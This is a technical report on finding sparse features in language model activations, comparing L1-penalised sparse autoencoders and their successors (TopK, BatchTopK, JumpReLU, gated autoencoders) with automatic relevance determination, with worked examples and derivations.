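# Automatic relevance determination and L1 penalties as ways to find sparse features in neural network activations

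## Activations, dictionaries and three meanings of "sparser"

Automatic relevance determination (ARD) and the L1 penalty are two methods for explaining data with a few features out of a large set of candidates. Both come from statistics, where people mostly use them for regression. The L1 penalty is now also used in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers there try to rewrite the numbers inside a language model as sums of a few meaningful parts. Their first widely used tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, uses an L1 penalty to keep the number of parts small. ARD is a different method with the same aim, and it has proven advantages for some problems. Whether those advantages carry over to neural networks depends on what the numbers inside a network are like and on what "few" means.

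### From neurons to directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. For each input, such as one token of text (a word or piece of a word), a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small language model often used in experiments, the vectors passed from layer to layer have 512 entries.

Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time often reveals little about what the network has detected, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

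One proposed explanation is superposition. Suppose a network represents more features than a layer has neurons. The features cannot each have their own neuron, but each can have its own direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, if the directions are allowed to overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in a two-dimensional space, where a purple such as (1, 1) is red plus blue. When directions overlap, each active feature slightly alters the readings of the others. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once, so superposition requires the number of active features to be far smaller than the number of neurons, which is in turn far smaller than the total number of features.

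However, polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence for superposition. A network could have exactly as many features as dimensions and still have polysemantic neurons because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, nothing forces the learned directions to line up with the coordinate axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that random initial weights and regularisation during training can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

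Bricken and colleagues give a calculation to the same effect. They consider one neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

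Extracting readable features with a method is also weak evidence for superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary learning, the family of methods described below, can extract such features even without superposition. The idea that activations contain many sparse, overlapping features is therefore a working hypothesis. The arguments for and against sparsity itself are discussed later.

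### The equation both methods share

Written out, the hypothesis is

y = Φx + ε.

Here y is the activation vector, with n entries. The matrix Φ is the dictionary, and each of its m columns is a candidate feature direction. The vector x holds m coefficients, which give the amount of each feature in y, and ε is noise with variance λ. A dictionary is overcomplete when m is larger than n. *A New View of Automatic Relevance Determination* (Wipf and Nagarajan, 2007) analyses ARD for this equation. Bricken and colleagues use the same equation for language models, except that they add a constant vector to every reconstruction. This shared equation is why results about ARD are relevant to interpretability.

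An overcomplete dictionary leaves x undetermined. Take two dimensions and four features of length one:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1), φ₃ = (0.6, 0.8), φ₄ = (0.8, 0.6).

The vector y = (3, 4) equals 3φ₁ + 4φ₂, but it also equals 5φ₃ and infinitely many other mixtures of these features. They all fit y exactly, so we need another way to choose among them, and we usually prefer the one with the fewest nonzero coefficients. The number of nonzero coefficients is called L0, and the set of features that have them is called the support. Here we would choose 5φ₃, which has an L0 of 1, over 3φ₁ + 4φ₂, which has an L0 of 2. Finding the smallest L0 exactly is NP-hard and impractical for large dictionaries, so every usable method replaces the count with something easier to optimize.

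A further difficulty with activations is that Φ is unknown. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, distinguish two meanings of "feature". The first is an unknown direction that the network itself uses, if such directions exist. This report calls these true features. The second is a column of a dictionary fitted to the activations. The hope is that every true feature has a column close to it. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

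### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and the coefficients together. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes all the coefficients in one pass:

x = ReLU(W(y − b) + c).

W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants called biases. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This step matters most for sparsity because it gives any feature with a negative score a coefficient of exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ŷ = Φx + b, where the weight matrix Φ is the dictionary.

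Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following small, on average over a large stock of activation vectors:

‖y − ŷ‖² + τ Σ|xᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients multiplied by a weight τ that the researcher chooses. Doubling the length of a column of Φ and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but makes the penalty smaller, so a network could shrink the penalty towards zero without becoming any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every column at one. They also use the same matrix, transposed, for the encoder and decoder, because they think the same direction should both detect and define a feature.

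In practice, the scale is much larger than in the two-dimensional example. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on them. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

They tried several existing dictionary learning algorithms that were more careful, but settled on the autoencoder for two reasons. First, it can handle billions of examples. Second, a stronger algorithm might be too strong and recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read out, because the network is certainly not solving an NP-hard problem at every layer. An autoencoder's encoder looks a lot like a layer of the network, so it should be about as powerful. The same worry applies to ARD, which in its classical form optimises iteratively, whereas the encoder makes a single pass. ARD may therefore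 solve the equation better without describing the network better.

### Two ways to use a prior

The difference between L1 and ARD is easiest to see with a coin. A Belgian one-euro coin spun on its edge 250 times came up heads 140 times. Hamaker analyzes this result in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the "Unfair" Euro Coin*. Let p be the coin's chance of landing heads.

A prior is a probability distribution over p that expresses which values seemed plausible before the spins. Under a flat prior, every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A narrower prior concentrates around one half. The width of the prior is a hyperparameter because it describes how much p is expected to vary between coins, whereas p describes this coin alone.

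One approach is to fix the prior and find the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable p given the data. With a flat prior, this estimate is 140/250 = 0.56, and a coin with that p would produce exactly 140 heads in 250 tosses with probability 0.051.

The other way is to average the probability of 140 heads over every p, weighted by the prior. This average is called the marginal likelihood, or the evidence. For the flat prior it is only 0.0040, because most of the coins that a flat prior allows would almost never give 140 heads. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, calls the drop from the best fit to the average the Occam factor. Here it is about 0.08, and it penalizes unused flexibility. A coin fixed at p = 0.5 has no flexibility to penalize. Its marginal likelihood is 0.0084, about twice that of the flat prior, even though p = 0.5 fits the data worse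 than p = 0.56 does.

The marginal likelihood depends on the width of the prior, so one can choose the width that maximises it. Hamaker does this with a family of bell-shaped priors centred on one half. The best of them gives a marginal likelihood of 0.0162, which is 1.94 times that of the fair coin. Under that prior the most probable p is about 0.544, a somewhat smaller bias than the raw count suggests.

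If the coin had come up heads 130 times, the best width would have been zero, as it would for any count from 118 to 132. In that range, the deviation from 125 is no larger than a fair coin would produce by chance. Any widening of the prior lowers the marginal likelihood, so p ends up at exactly one half. This result follows from averaging over p and then tuning the width, without anyone setting a threshold.

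Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives the coefficient xᵢ of each dictionary feature a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with its own variance γᵢ. It chooses the variances that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood of the data averaged over all possible coefficients, weighted by the prior. When γᵢ falls to zero, the coefficient is zero as well, and the feature drops out.

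L1 works the first way. The penalty is fixed in advance and is the same for every feature, and the fit finds the best coefficients under it. In regression with a known Φ, this is the Lasso. It can be read as a MAP estimate in which the penalty comes from the logarithm of a sharply peaked Laplace prior, but this reading should not be taken too seriously. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) points out that the Lasso is not a good way to estimate coefficients that do follow a Laplace distribution. People use L1 because it is easy to optimise and gives exact zeros, whether or not they believe the coefficients follow that prior.

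Estimates can depend heavily on which unknowns are averaged over and which are optimised. In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay considers four quantities that share one prior variance and have noisy measurements of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Tuning the variance by marginal likelihood gives estimates of about ±2.8 and ±2.5. Averaging over the variance first, and then finding the most probable quantities, gives nearly the same result. He then adds four unmeasured quantities. The tuned estimates do not change, as they should not, but averaging over the variance first now shrinks the four measured values to about 0.04. An L1 fit with a fixed τ avoids this particular failure, because adding irrelevant unknowns does not change τ. But the example shows that the single most probable point can be a poor guide when many unknowns are badly determined, as they are in an overcomplete dictionary.

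So the question is whether averaging over the coefficients and tuning a variance for each feature finds a better sparse set than a fixed penalty does. To answer it, we first need to define "better" and "sparse".

### Three meanings of "sparser"

People who call one set of features sparser than another may mean that it uses fewer features per input, which L0 measures. They may mean that it uses fewer features across the whole data set, so the dictionary could be smaller. Or they may mean, less literally, that it has eliminated the spurious features and its support is closer to the true one.

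The four-feature dictionary above is enough to distinguish these three meanings. The table shows two fits to the same four activation vectors. Each entry lists the coefficients of φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄ in order.

| Activation vector | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 3, 4, 0, 0 |
| (4, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 4, 3, 0, 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 5) | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0, 0 |
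| Average L0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Features used at all | 4 | 2 |
| Correct supports, if only φ₁ and φ₂ are true features | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Correct supports, if all four are true and occur one at a time | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both fits reproduce every vector exactly, but fit A is sparser per input and fit B is sparser over the data set. We can't tell from y which fit has the right support, because that depends on how the network built the vectors, and the vectors are identical in both cases. The L1 penalty is lower for fit A (the absolute coefficients add up to 20, against 24 for fit B), so an L1 method that had to match these vectors exactly would return fit A however the network built them.

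The last two rows of the table cannot be filled in for a real language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery of the true structure as a separate outcome from reconstruction and sparsity. Recovery can be measured on synthetic data, where the experimenter made the dictionary. On natural activations, researchers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether a feature's description predicts when it will be active on new text.

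### Fixed and adaptive sparsity

The first two meanings differ largely in whether the set of active features can change between inputs. Under fixed sparsity, the same features are active for every input and the rest are never used, while under adaptive sparsity, each input has its own small set of active features. Adaptive sparsity seems better suited to language, since a line of Korean and an HTTP request presumably have little in common.

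Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, tested how adaptive and fixed methods differ. They generated 500,000 points in a 40-dimensional space, each lying in one of three flat four-dimensional subspaces. An ideal adaptive method would use four coefficients for each point, while an ideal fixed method would use the same twelve for every point, four for each subspace. A variational autoencoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but has an encoder that outputs a probability distribution for each coefficient, used 13 on all three subspaces, close to the fixed ideal. A sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty used 10, 11 and 8, so it did adapt, but it used at least twice as many coefficients as the data required. Both reconstructed the points almost perfectly.

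ARD can produce fixed or adaptive sparsity, depending on whether all inputs share the same variances. With shared variances, each feature has one γᵢ for the whole data set, and a feature whose variance reaches zero is removed for every input. The remaining features generally have nonzero coefficients on every input, so the sparsity is fixed. Per-input variances make the sparsity adaptive, but they require a new optimisation to fit γ for each activation vector. The claim that "ARD gives sparser features" is therefore incomplete unless the version is specified. Comparing shared-variance ARD with a sparse autoencoder means comparing a method that removes features from the dictionary with one that limits how many features are active on each input.

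### Comparing at equal reconstruction error

A count of active features (L0) means little without the reconstruction error, because any method with an adjustable sparsity setting can look sparser if that setting is changed. For example, raising τ in an L1-penalized fit of the four vectors in the table shrinks the coefficients, and once τ reaches 10, the solution that minimizes the penalized error is all zeros for all four. That is the lowest possible L0, but the reconstruction contains nothing. Cunningham and colleagues saw a milder form of this in practice, where dictionaries trained with a larger penalty weight reconstructed the activations less accurately.

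Lu and colleagues deal with this by matching error before they count active dimensions. No method came close to zero error on real images and language model activations, so they tuned the sparse autoencoders until their error roughly matched that of the variational autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend matching average sparsity instead. Both approaches are defensible because each fixes one side of the trade-off between error and sparsity and compares the methods on the other. Comparing methods at their published settings is not defensible, because those settings may match neither error nor sparsity.

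Even a comparison at matched error needs care. An L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so part of its error comes from coefficients that are too small rather than from a bad choice of features, and it may need extra features to reach the same error. Counting active features can also be difficult. ReLU produces exact zeros, but a variational autoencoder produces values that are merely small, so counting its active dimensions requires a threshold. Lu and colleagues use the threshold that splits the dimensions into two groups with as little variation as possible within each, so they don't have to pick one by hand for each experiment.

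Matching the errors makes fits comparable under the first two meanings of "sparser". It helps much less with the third, because fits A and B both have exactly zero error but at most one of them can have all the supports right.

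## The L1 penalty and what has replaced it in sparse autoencoders

An L1 penalty removes some features and shrinks the ones it keeps. A single coefficient is enough to show both effects.

### Soft thresholding

Take a dictionary with one feature of length one, so that the activation is just a number y, and choose x to minimise

½(y − x)² + τ|x|.

For positive x, the slope of this cost is x − y + τ, which is zero at x = y − τ. This solution is positive only if y is greater than τ. By symmetry, the solution for negative x is x = y + τ, which is negative only if y is less than −τ. When |y| is at most τ, the cost rises in both directions away from zero, so the best x is exactly zero. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding: x is zero if |y| is at most τ, and otherwise x is y moved towards zero by τ.

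With τ = 1, y = 5 gives x = 4 and y = 1.5 gives x = 0.5. Both values shrink by 1, which is a fifth of the larger and two thirds of the smaller.

An L0 penalty of the same weight adds τ for any nonzero x, whatever its size, so the best nonzero x is y itself. The best x overall is y if ½y² exceeds τ, and zero otherwise. With τ = 1 the cutoff is about 1.41, so 5 and 1.5 are both left unchanged. This is hard thresholding, and most of the methods that replaced L1 in sparse autoencoders are versions of it.

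The Lasso extends the L1 calculation to many features. If the features are orthogonal, it soft-thresholds each coefficient separately. If they overlap, changing one coefficient changes the residual left for the others to fit, so the solver has to adjust them together. This causes problems when features are strongly correlated.

The autoencoder objective given earlier has no factor of ½, so the amount subtracted is τ/2. A ReLU encoder can subtract this amount through its bias. If its scores would otherwise equal the right coefficients, lowering the bias by τ/2 makes the encoder apply soft thresholding to positive values, which also shrinks the coefficients that remain nonzero.

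### What convexity buys, and when it is lost

L1 became the usual substitute for L0 because it is the closest convex one. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Consider one coefficient between −1 and 1. Its L0 is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. A convex function that never exceeds L0 can be at most 0 at zero and at most 1 at the two ends, so between those points it must lie on or below the straight lines that join them. Those lines are |x|. Adding up over the coefficients gives the L1 penalty. (The limited range matters. Over the whole number line, a convex function that never exceeds 1 has to be constant, and a constant penalty is useless.)

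With a fixed dictionary, the L1 objective is convex in x. If no small change to the coefficients improves the objective, no large change does either, so a solver can start anywhere without getting stuck at a suboptimal solution. However, the solution that minimizes the L1 objective can still have the wrong set of nonzero coefficients.

The guarantee no longer holds when the dictionary is learned too. Suppose y = 1, and both the dictionary entry φ and the coefficient x are unknown. The pairs φ = 2, x = ½ and φ = ½, x = 2 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, φ and x are both 1.25, so φx is about 1.56 and the fit is bad. A convex cost cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this cost is not convex.

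A nonlinear encoder also makes the loss non-convex, even if the dictionary stays fixed. Let φ = 1 and y = 1, and let the encoder compute x = ReLU(wy). The squared error is 1 at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1, so convexity would require it to be at most ½ at the midpoint, w = 0, but it is 1. The error is also constant for all negative w, so the gradient there is zero and gradient descent cannot change w. Similarly, many features in large autoencoders stop activating and never recover. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of features died this way without countermeasures.

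With a fixed dictionary, finding the coefficients under an L1 penalty is a convex problem, as in the Lasso, so any local minimum is also a global one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) describes training with an L1 penalty as convex, but the autoencoders trained in that paper are not convex problems and lack this guarantee. L1 is still useful in an autoencoder because it provides a gradient. L0 is flat everywhere except at zero, so it gives gradient descent no direction, while L1 pushes every positive coefficient down at a constant rate, which causes the same shrinkage as in the Lasso.

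### The scale loophole

When the dictionary is learned, the network can also exploit the loophole mentioned earlier, lowering the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its dictionary columns. The usual remedy is still to hold every column at length one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, by rescaling the columns after every training update and removing the part of each gradient that would only change a column's length. An alternative is to weight each coefficient by the length of its column. The penalty then becomes τ Σ xᵢ‖φᵢ‖, which the network can't lower by shrinking coefficients and lengthening columns to match. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that this version needs no constraint on the columns.

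Column lengths also matter after training. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a coefficient of 1 can represent different amounts of change in the activation in two dictionaries, so researchers who edit activations through their features have to record the lengths.

### Feature suppression

Fixing the column lengths does not prevent shrinkage, which Wright and Sharkey (2024) call feature suppression. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, they calculated how large it should be and then looked for it in trained autoencoders. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions n, so an isolated feature with true strength g gets the coefficient g − τn/2, and any feature weaker than τn/2 disappears. In this calculation, the shrinkage does not depend on how often the feature occurs.

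They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, with τ = 0.002. Since n is 512, the formula predicts that every active coefficient shrinks by about 0.51. In the first five layers, the reconstructions averaged only 84% to 89% of the length of the original activation vectors, compared with 99.5% in the last layer.

These percentages are an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because a reconstruction that misses a feature altogether is usually too short as well. A repair that Wright and Sharkey tried gives a better idea of the penalty's share. They froze the encoder, so that the same features stayed active on the same inputs, and retrained the decoder and one scaling factor per feature without any penalty. The lengths in the first five layers rose to between 92% and 98%, and the reconstruction error fell by about 9%. Replacing the original activations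 with reconstructions had raised the language model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its next-token predictions are, and the retraining removed 24% of that increase. Training only the scaling factors reduced the reconstruction error by 6% and removed 16% of the increase in perplexity.

The correction a feature needed depended on its strength, as the simple formula predicted, but also on its frequency. Wright and Sharkey suspect that this happens because interference from other features makes the encoder's estimates of rare features noisier.

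Statisticians have long repaired the Lasso in a similar way, by using it to select features and then refitting those features without the penalty. In an autoencoder, though, refitting recovers only part of the reconstruction quality lost to L1. Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, kept each input's active features fixed, and solved for the coefficients that reconstructed the input best. In L1 autoencoders the coefficients tended to rise, as expected after shrinkage. But the refitted L1 autoencoders were still worse than autoencoders trained without the penalty. L1 had therefore also worsened the dictionary or the choice of features, which refitting the coefficients cannot fix.

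### Separating selection from size

An L1 autoencoder uses one set of numbers both to determine which features are active and to estimate how much of each is present. The replacements separate these tasks. The table shows the results of applying several of their rules to the same made-up encoder scores for four features on two inputs. Every rule leaves an average of two features active per input (an L0 of 2).

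| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder scores | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Subtract 1, then ReLU (as under L1) | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.8, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

Gated autoencoders keep the L1 penalty but limit what it can affect. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature a gate score and a magnitude score. The feature is active if its gate score is positive, and the magnitude score then sets its coefficient. The penalty applies only to the gate scores. To make sure the gates detect something useful, an extra loss term trains the gate scores to reconstruct the activation too, through a frozen copy of the decoder.

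Each training step of the gated autoencoder takes 50% more computation, so the team gave the ordinary L1 autoencoders 50% larger dictionaries. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the gated version still preserved the model's predictions comparably well with about half as many active features. Its reconstructions had roughly the right length, while those of the L1 autoencoders became shorter as τ increased. Raters who did not know which autoencoder a feature came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable; the small difference in favour of gating was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

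TopK drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. The researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a τ that produces it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that TopK reconstructed activations better than L1 at equal L0, and that the gap widened with larger dictionaries. When they refitted the coefficients of TopK autoencoders, the values did not tend to rise, so the shrinkage was gone. They scaled the method to 16 million features on GPT-4, but when they inserted that autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4, its predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

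TopK's weakness is that it keeps the same number of features for every input. In the table, it drops a feature with a score of 3 from input A but keeps one with a score of 0.8 for input B. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) sets only the average number of features per input. It pools the scores from a batch of n inputs and keeps the nk largest. After training, the autoencoder instead uses one global threshold, so that an input's result doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. This threshold is estimated from the smallest score kept in each of several batches.

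Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0 on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The number of active features varied by token, from one on some to more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active features were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold θᵢ. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. The penalty is τ times L0. For almost any single input, a slight change in a threshold doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a few inputs have scores just above the threshold and lose the feature when it rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average and estimate it from the inputs whose scores fall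 in a narrow window around θᵢ. Training applies the trade-off behind hard thresholding to each feature, raising its threshold if the activations at the threshold reduce the reconstruction error by less than τ and lowering it if they reduce the error by more.

On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than gating at every level of sparsity and at least as well as TopK. It produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. With JumpReLU, L0 again depends on τ, so reaching a particular L0 takes several training runs.

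Karvonen and colleagues changed the penalty but not the encoder. Their method, p-annealing, replaces Σ|xᵢ| with Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, coefficients of 4 and 0.25 add 4 and 0.25 to the sum. At p = 0.2 they add about 1.3 and 0.8, which is much closer to counting each once. The penalty then pushes the larger coefficient down only about a ninth as hard as the smaller one, so strong features shrink less. ARD also shrinks strong features less, but by a different rule. Starting directly at a low p works badly because training gets stuck in poor local optima, whereas starting with L1 first brings it to a reasonable region.

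They tested p-annealing on small language models trained on chess and Othello games, where researchers can list in advance what the model should represent, such as a knight on a given square. For each property, they found the feature that detected it best, then averaged the detection scores, which range from 0 to 1. By this measure, p-annealing beat a constant L1 penalty and did about as well as gating, without gating's additional computation. But the best score any of their autoencoders reached for the position of chess pieces was 0.48, while linear classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.98, so the activations contained information that mostly no single feature captured.

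### Better reconstruction is not recovery

The ranking among these replacements is less certain than their advantage over L1. Each team's results favoured its own method. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall, *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU was equal or slightly better, and Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK performed better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level tested, but its advantage in preserving the model's predictions appeared only at the sparsest level, with 16 active features. Bussmann and colleagues also object that the earlier JumpReLU comparison used autoencoders with noticeably different L0.

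None of these comparisons tests whether the features are the true ones. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary with unlimited features, which could have one feature pointing in almost exactly the direction of each activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation vector nearly perfectly with k = 1 but reveal no structure.

In an experiment by Lamsiyah and colleagues on synthetic data with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. Group Bias Adaptation, a newer method that sets targets for how often groups of features should activate, recovered all the features when its targets covered the true frequencies but only 3.9% when they did not. TopK has no L1 shrinkage at either value of k, so removing shrinkage was not enough to ensure recovery. The assumptions about how many features are active, and how often, mattered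 far more in this experiment.

### What practitioners train now

The large public collections of autoencoders have moved away from L1. *Gemma Scope*, with more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million features in its main release, used JumpReLU in 2024. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare their own collection for the Qwen3 language models, trained towards a target L0 of 80 or 160, with Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, and the other three use JumpReLU.

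BatchTopK is common in smaller research projects. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies how long features stay active across a text, uses it for all its autoencoders. Outside language models, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies it to a network that works with molecules, with an average of 64 active features out of 1,024 and no L1 weight to tune. These are examples rather than a full survey, and companies may train other kinds internally. L1 autoencoders are also still used as baselines, including in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

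Much current work therefore already uses non-convex sparsity without Bayesian averaging. These methods can still be described in terms of priors. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives a prior on the coefficients for TopK and another for BatchTopK. The two look alike, except that TopK gives each input its own multiplier on the sparsity constraint, while BatchTopK uses one multiplier for the whole batch. Both methods differ from ARD because the autoencoder computes a single set of coefficients for each input, and its training never averages over alternative sets.

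An L1 autoencoder is a weak baseline for ARD. If ARD beats it only because ARD shrinks strong coefficients less, a learned threshold might have done equally well with much less computation. A fair test would use JumpReLU or BatchTopK as the baseline. ARD might still have an advantage in setting the level of sparsity from the data. Researchers have to choose k or τ for the autoencoders, usually by training several and comparing them, whereas ARD fits a separate variance for each feature by maximizing the marginal likelihood, given a value for the noise variance λ.

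## How automatic relevance determination prunes features

ARD began as a way to stop neural networks from overfitting to irrelevant inputs. In any finite data set, an irrelevant input correlates slightly with the output by chance, so an ordinary network gives it some weight even with regularisation. MacKay and Neal proposed giving each input its own regularisation constant and inferring all the constants from the data. A large constant keeps that input's weights close to zero.

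*Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes MacKay's use of ARD in a 1993 contest to forecast a building's energy use, which he won by a significant margin. It is less clear how much ARD contributed to the win. When he trained his finished networks further with only three shared constants, their error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30%. But on the contest's test data, ARD improved predictions for two of the three quantities in the first problem (electricity and cooling water) and worsened them for the third (heating water). MacKay thought ARD might have helped most by guiding his choice of inputs. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), Neal also found a Bayesian approach using Monte Carlo sampling effective for determining which inputs matter.

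Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, applied ARD to the terms of a sum instead of the inputs of a network. The relevance vector machine predicts with a weighted sum of functions, one centred on each training example, and every weight has its own prior variance. Most of these variances fall to zero during fitting. On regression benchmarks, it used on average 15% as many functions as a support vector machine, the standard method at the time, with 14% less error. On classification benchmarks, it used 17% as many, with 8% more error. In this report, ARD means the same method with the columns of a dictionary in place of Tipping's functions.

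### The cost that ARD minimises

Since ARD gives each coefficient xᵢ in y = Φx + ε an independent Gaussian prior with variance γᵢ, the activation vector y is a sum of independent Gaussian vectors. It is therefore Gaussian too, and its covariance is the sum of theirs:

Σ = λI + ΦΓΦᵀ.

I is the identity matrix and Γ is the diagonal matrix of the variances. The coefficients no longer appear, because this distribution already averages over all their values. Taking −2 times the logarithm of the probability of y, and dropping a constant, gives the cost

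L(γ) = log|Σ| + yᵀΣ⁻¹y.

The second term is large when y is surprising under the model, and it falls as the model's variance in the direction of y increases. The first term grows with every variance, because the determinant |Σ| measures the size of the region of activation space that is plausible under the model. This term acts as the Occam factor from the coin example: it penalizes the model for spreading probability over vectors that did not occur.

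The four-feature dictionary from earlier shows the trade-off. Let y = (3, 4) and λ = 1. For each set of active features, the table uses the variances that minimise the cost.

| Active features | Variances | log\|Σ\| | yᵀΣ⁻¹y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| φ₁ | 8 | 2.20 | 17 | 19.20 |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | 8 and 15 | 4.97 | 2 | 6.97 |
| φ₃ | 24 | 3.22 | 1 | 4.22 |

Using φ₁ and φ₂ together makes y plausible, but it makes (3, −4) equally plausible. Using φ₃ alone concentrates the probability along a line that passes through y.

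Once the variances are settled, ARD estimates the coefficients by their posterior mean, which is their average value given y:

x = ΓΦᵀΣ⁻¹y.

In the last row of the table, φ₃ gets a coefficient of 4.8 and the other features get zero.

### Why a variance reaches exactly zero

With one feature of length one, y is a number, Σ is λ + γ, and the cost is

log(λ + γ) + y²/(λ + γ).

The slope of the cost is zero where λ + γ = y². If y² is larger than λ, the best variance γ is y² − λ. If y² is smaller, the cost increases with γ from zero onward, and since a variance can't be negative, the minimum is at γ = 0. Both cases fit the formula γ = max(0, y² − λ).

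The posterior mean is yγ/(γ + λ). Above the threshold this equals y − λ/y, and below it the coefficient is zero. The threshold is √λ, one standard deviation of the noise. With λ = 1, this can be set beside L1 with τ = 1, the soft thresholding of the previous section:

| y | L1 coefficient | ARD coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.8 |

The two methods keep the same features here and differ only in how much they shrink them. L1 subtracts 1 from everything it keeps, while ARD subtracts 1/y, so ARD shrinks strong features very little. Statisticians already knew ARD's rule as the non-negative garrote, and Wipf and Nagarajan note that ARD reduces to it whenever the features are orthogonal and have length one.

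With overlapping features, the best value for one variance depends on the others. Faul and Tipping (2001), in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, showed that it still has a closed form. Hold the other variances fixed and let Σ₋ᵢ be the covariance without feature i. Two numbers then determine the result:

sᵢ = φᵢᵀΣ₋ᵢ⁻¹φᵢ and qᵢ = φᵢᵀΣ₋ᵢ⁻¹y.

The quantity sᵢ measures how much the feature would inflate the determinant, and qᵢ measures how much it would help to explain y. If qᵢ² is greater than sᵢ, the best variance is (qᵢ² − sᵢ)/sᵢ². Otherwise it is exactly zero. *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (Ament and Gomes, 2021) restates this condition in terms of the residual, the part of y that the other features leave unexplained. ARD keeps a feature only if its suitably normalised correlation with the residual is larger than the standard deviation of the noise.

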